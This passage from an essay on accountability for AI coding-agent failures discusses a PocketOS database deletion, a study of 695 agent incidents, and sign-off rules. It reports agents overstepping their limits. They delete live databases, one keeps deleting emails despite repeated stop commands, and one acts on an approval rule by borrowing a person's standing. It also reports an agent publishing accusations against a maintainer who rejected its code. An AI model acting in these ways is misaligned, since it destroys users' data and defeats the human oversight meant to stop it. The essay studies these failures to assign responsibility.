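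Railway is probably the most responsible for the severity of the loss. It already had a simple remedy but had not applied it to one route. It was also inviting customers to connect AI agents to its service, so it had reason to expect such mistakes. PocketOS comes next, because of the token and the missing backup. Cursor's responsibility is harder to judge without knowing the approval settings, but Crane's complaint is fair if Cursor advertised guardrails that did not work. He postponed the question of how much responsibility lay with the model. Anthropic could have foreseen such a deletion only in general terms.

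On Kiener's account, all four organisations could owe the rental companies an explanation, whether or not they were to blame. Crane and Railway each gave a detailed one. The agent's confession is no substitute for an explanation from the organisations, because an agent cannot compensate anyone or decide to run a company differently.

### What 695 failures have in common

Two incidents are too few to show how agents usually fail. Wang and colleagues studied 695, drawn from two public databases of AI incidents that held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched the records for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot", and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They checked each candidate against its sources and dropped 255, mostly because the system was not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure did not arise in the agent's interaction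 with people.

Two of the researchers sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, which they developed from the cases and revised more than sixteen times. One incident could belong to several types. They also recorded whether a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions or the agent worked alone between check-ins. They agreed well when they separately classified the same 139 incidents. In a sample of 280 records excluded by the search, they found 23 that belonged in the study. If the other excluded records were similar, the search missed about 230 incidents.

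Three of the types correspond to an expert's difficulties in noticing an error and stepping in:

| Type of failure | All 695 incidents | Person involved throughout (453) | Agent working alone (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error before it had further effects | 152 (22%) | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The failure was visible, but there was no real chance to stop it | 60 (9%) | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
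| Someone tried to stop the agent or take over, and failed | 42 (6%) | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |

The largest difference is in the middle row. When an agent worked alone, people were far more often left watching damage they could not prevent, as at PocketOS. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers defined the groups, since an agent working alone by definition gives people fewer chances to step in. They also warn that the counts cover publicly reported incidents and don't measure how often each failure happens in use.

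Unnoticed errors made up a smaller share of the incidents in which agents worked alone. People are more likely to notice a deleted database than an invented reference in a consultant's report, which looks much like a real one. But agents can also make mistakes that are easy to miss. An agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. The true share of unnoticed errors is probably higher, because an incident database cannot include errors that nobody has ever noticed.

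Even an expert who notices a problem in time may be unable to take control. A director of alignment at Meta, whose work concerns keeping AI systems under control, watched an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her emails. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on until she reached her computer and shut down the program. By then it had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

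The collection is too broad to give a failure rate for coding agents. It includes chatbots, voice assistants and a Tesla driving on Autopilot, and in about two-thirds of the incidents a person was involved throughout. It is mainly useful for showing how safeguards fail. An approval step may be missing for the one action that matters, the agent may skip it, or people may stop reading what they approve. At Amazon, the agent inherited the standing of the person the approval rule was supposed to check. Wang and colleagues conclude that whoever configured the system is partly responsible, because that person decides what users can see, stop and undo.

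### Rules that name a person

Some software projects deal with uncertainty about who is responsible by attaching a person's name to every change. The Linux kernel requires a line in which a named person certifies that they have the right to submit the code. Its guidance on AI assistants allows only people to add this line, and makes the submitter responsible for reviewing AI-written code and for the whole contribution.

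Open-source maintainers have good reason to want a person they can question. Wang and colleagues describe a volunteer maintainer who rejected an agent's contribution because it was AI-generated. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination. A human submitter can explain a change, repair it later, and lose the project's trust by behaving badly.

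The sign-off that Treadwell reportedly described differs because it names a second person. A junior engineer would submit the change, and a senior colleague who had not worked on it would answer for letting it through. This could catch mistakes that the junior lacks the experience to see. It could also give a few people more work than they can do properly. Suppose a senior engineer covers eight juniors who each submit five AI-assisted changes a day, and a careful review takes 15 minutes:

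8 × 5 × 15 = 600 minutes, or 10 hours a day

These figures are invented, but senior engineers do face this pressure. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, cites a 2025 survey in which nearly 30% of senior engineers said that correcting AI output took up most of the time it had saved them, compared with 17% of juniors. An Amazon engineer told her that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they had stopped reviewing code. Amazon had cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in the months before the March meeting. Some of its engineers said the cuts had left them with more urgent incidents to handle, but the company disputed this.

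The companies that sell coding agents place much of the risk on the user. AWS told The Stack that users configure which actions Kiro can take. Cursor advised people to review every command and use version control so they could restore changed files. This advice is sensible, but version control for a project's files cannot restore a database on another company's computers. Software contracts also commonly limit what a vendor must pay when its product causes a loss. Crane said he had contacted lawyers. The EU's new product liability rules would not help a European firm in the same position, because they do not cover purely business losses.

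### When an approver has real control

It is fair to blame someone for what they signed only if they had the knowledge and the choice that Matthias requires. Linux contributors usually have both, so the rule makes them responsible for something they control. They can read the whole change before anything runs and decline to submit it if they do not understand it. Other developers then review it.

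A programmer who approves an agent's commands one at a time is in a weaker position, because people facing a long run of such prompts miss most of the dangerous ones. A senior engineer with 10 hours of reviews to fit into a day is in a weaker position too. If that engineer passes a faulty change, the employer can point to the engineer's signature, even though the employer set the workload that made careful reading impossible. That would put the engineer in a moral crumple zone. If the employer had reason to expect the reviews to fail, the Paris court's reasoning about Air France flight 447 would count against the employer as well.

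There is still a good case for holding the approver responsible. The approver is often the only person who knows what the change is for and what it might break, and who can also refuse it. The vendor cannot know that a company keeps its customers' bookings in a particular storage volume. If approvers were never held responsible, they would have less reason to read what they approve, and managers would have less reason to listen to their objections. An approver who expects to be held responsible can demand more time, narrower permissions or a working backup before signing.

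The approver may also have caused their own lack of control, like the drunk driver in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, took this view after Claude Code deleted his live database. A mistake in setting up a new laptop had led the automation to treat the live system as safe to delete. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and removed checks that should have prevented the deletion, and he told Nolan he hoped people would learn from his mistakes. He recovered the data with help from AWS.

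This argument is convincing for someone like Grigorev, who chose the tool, the permissions and the pace of work. It is much weaker for an employee whose company sets a target for using AI, sets the account's permissions and decides how many changes need approval. Such an employee should answer for approving a change they had time to read and could have refused. If they lacked the time or could not refuse, the company should answer for the change. It should also answer for any account that lets an agent act without the required approval.
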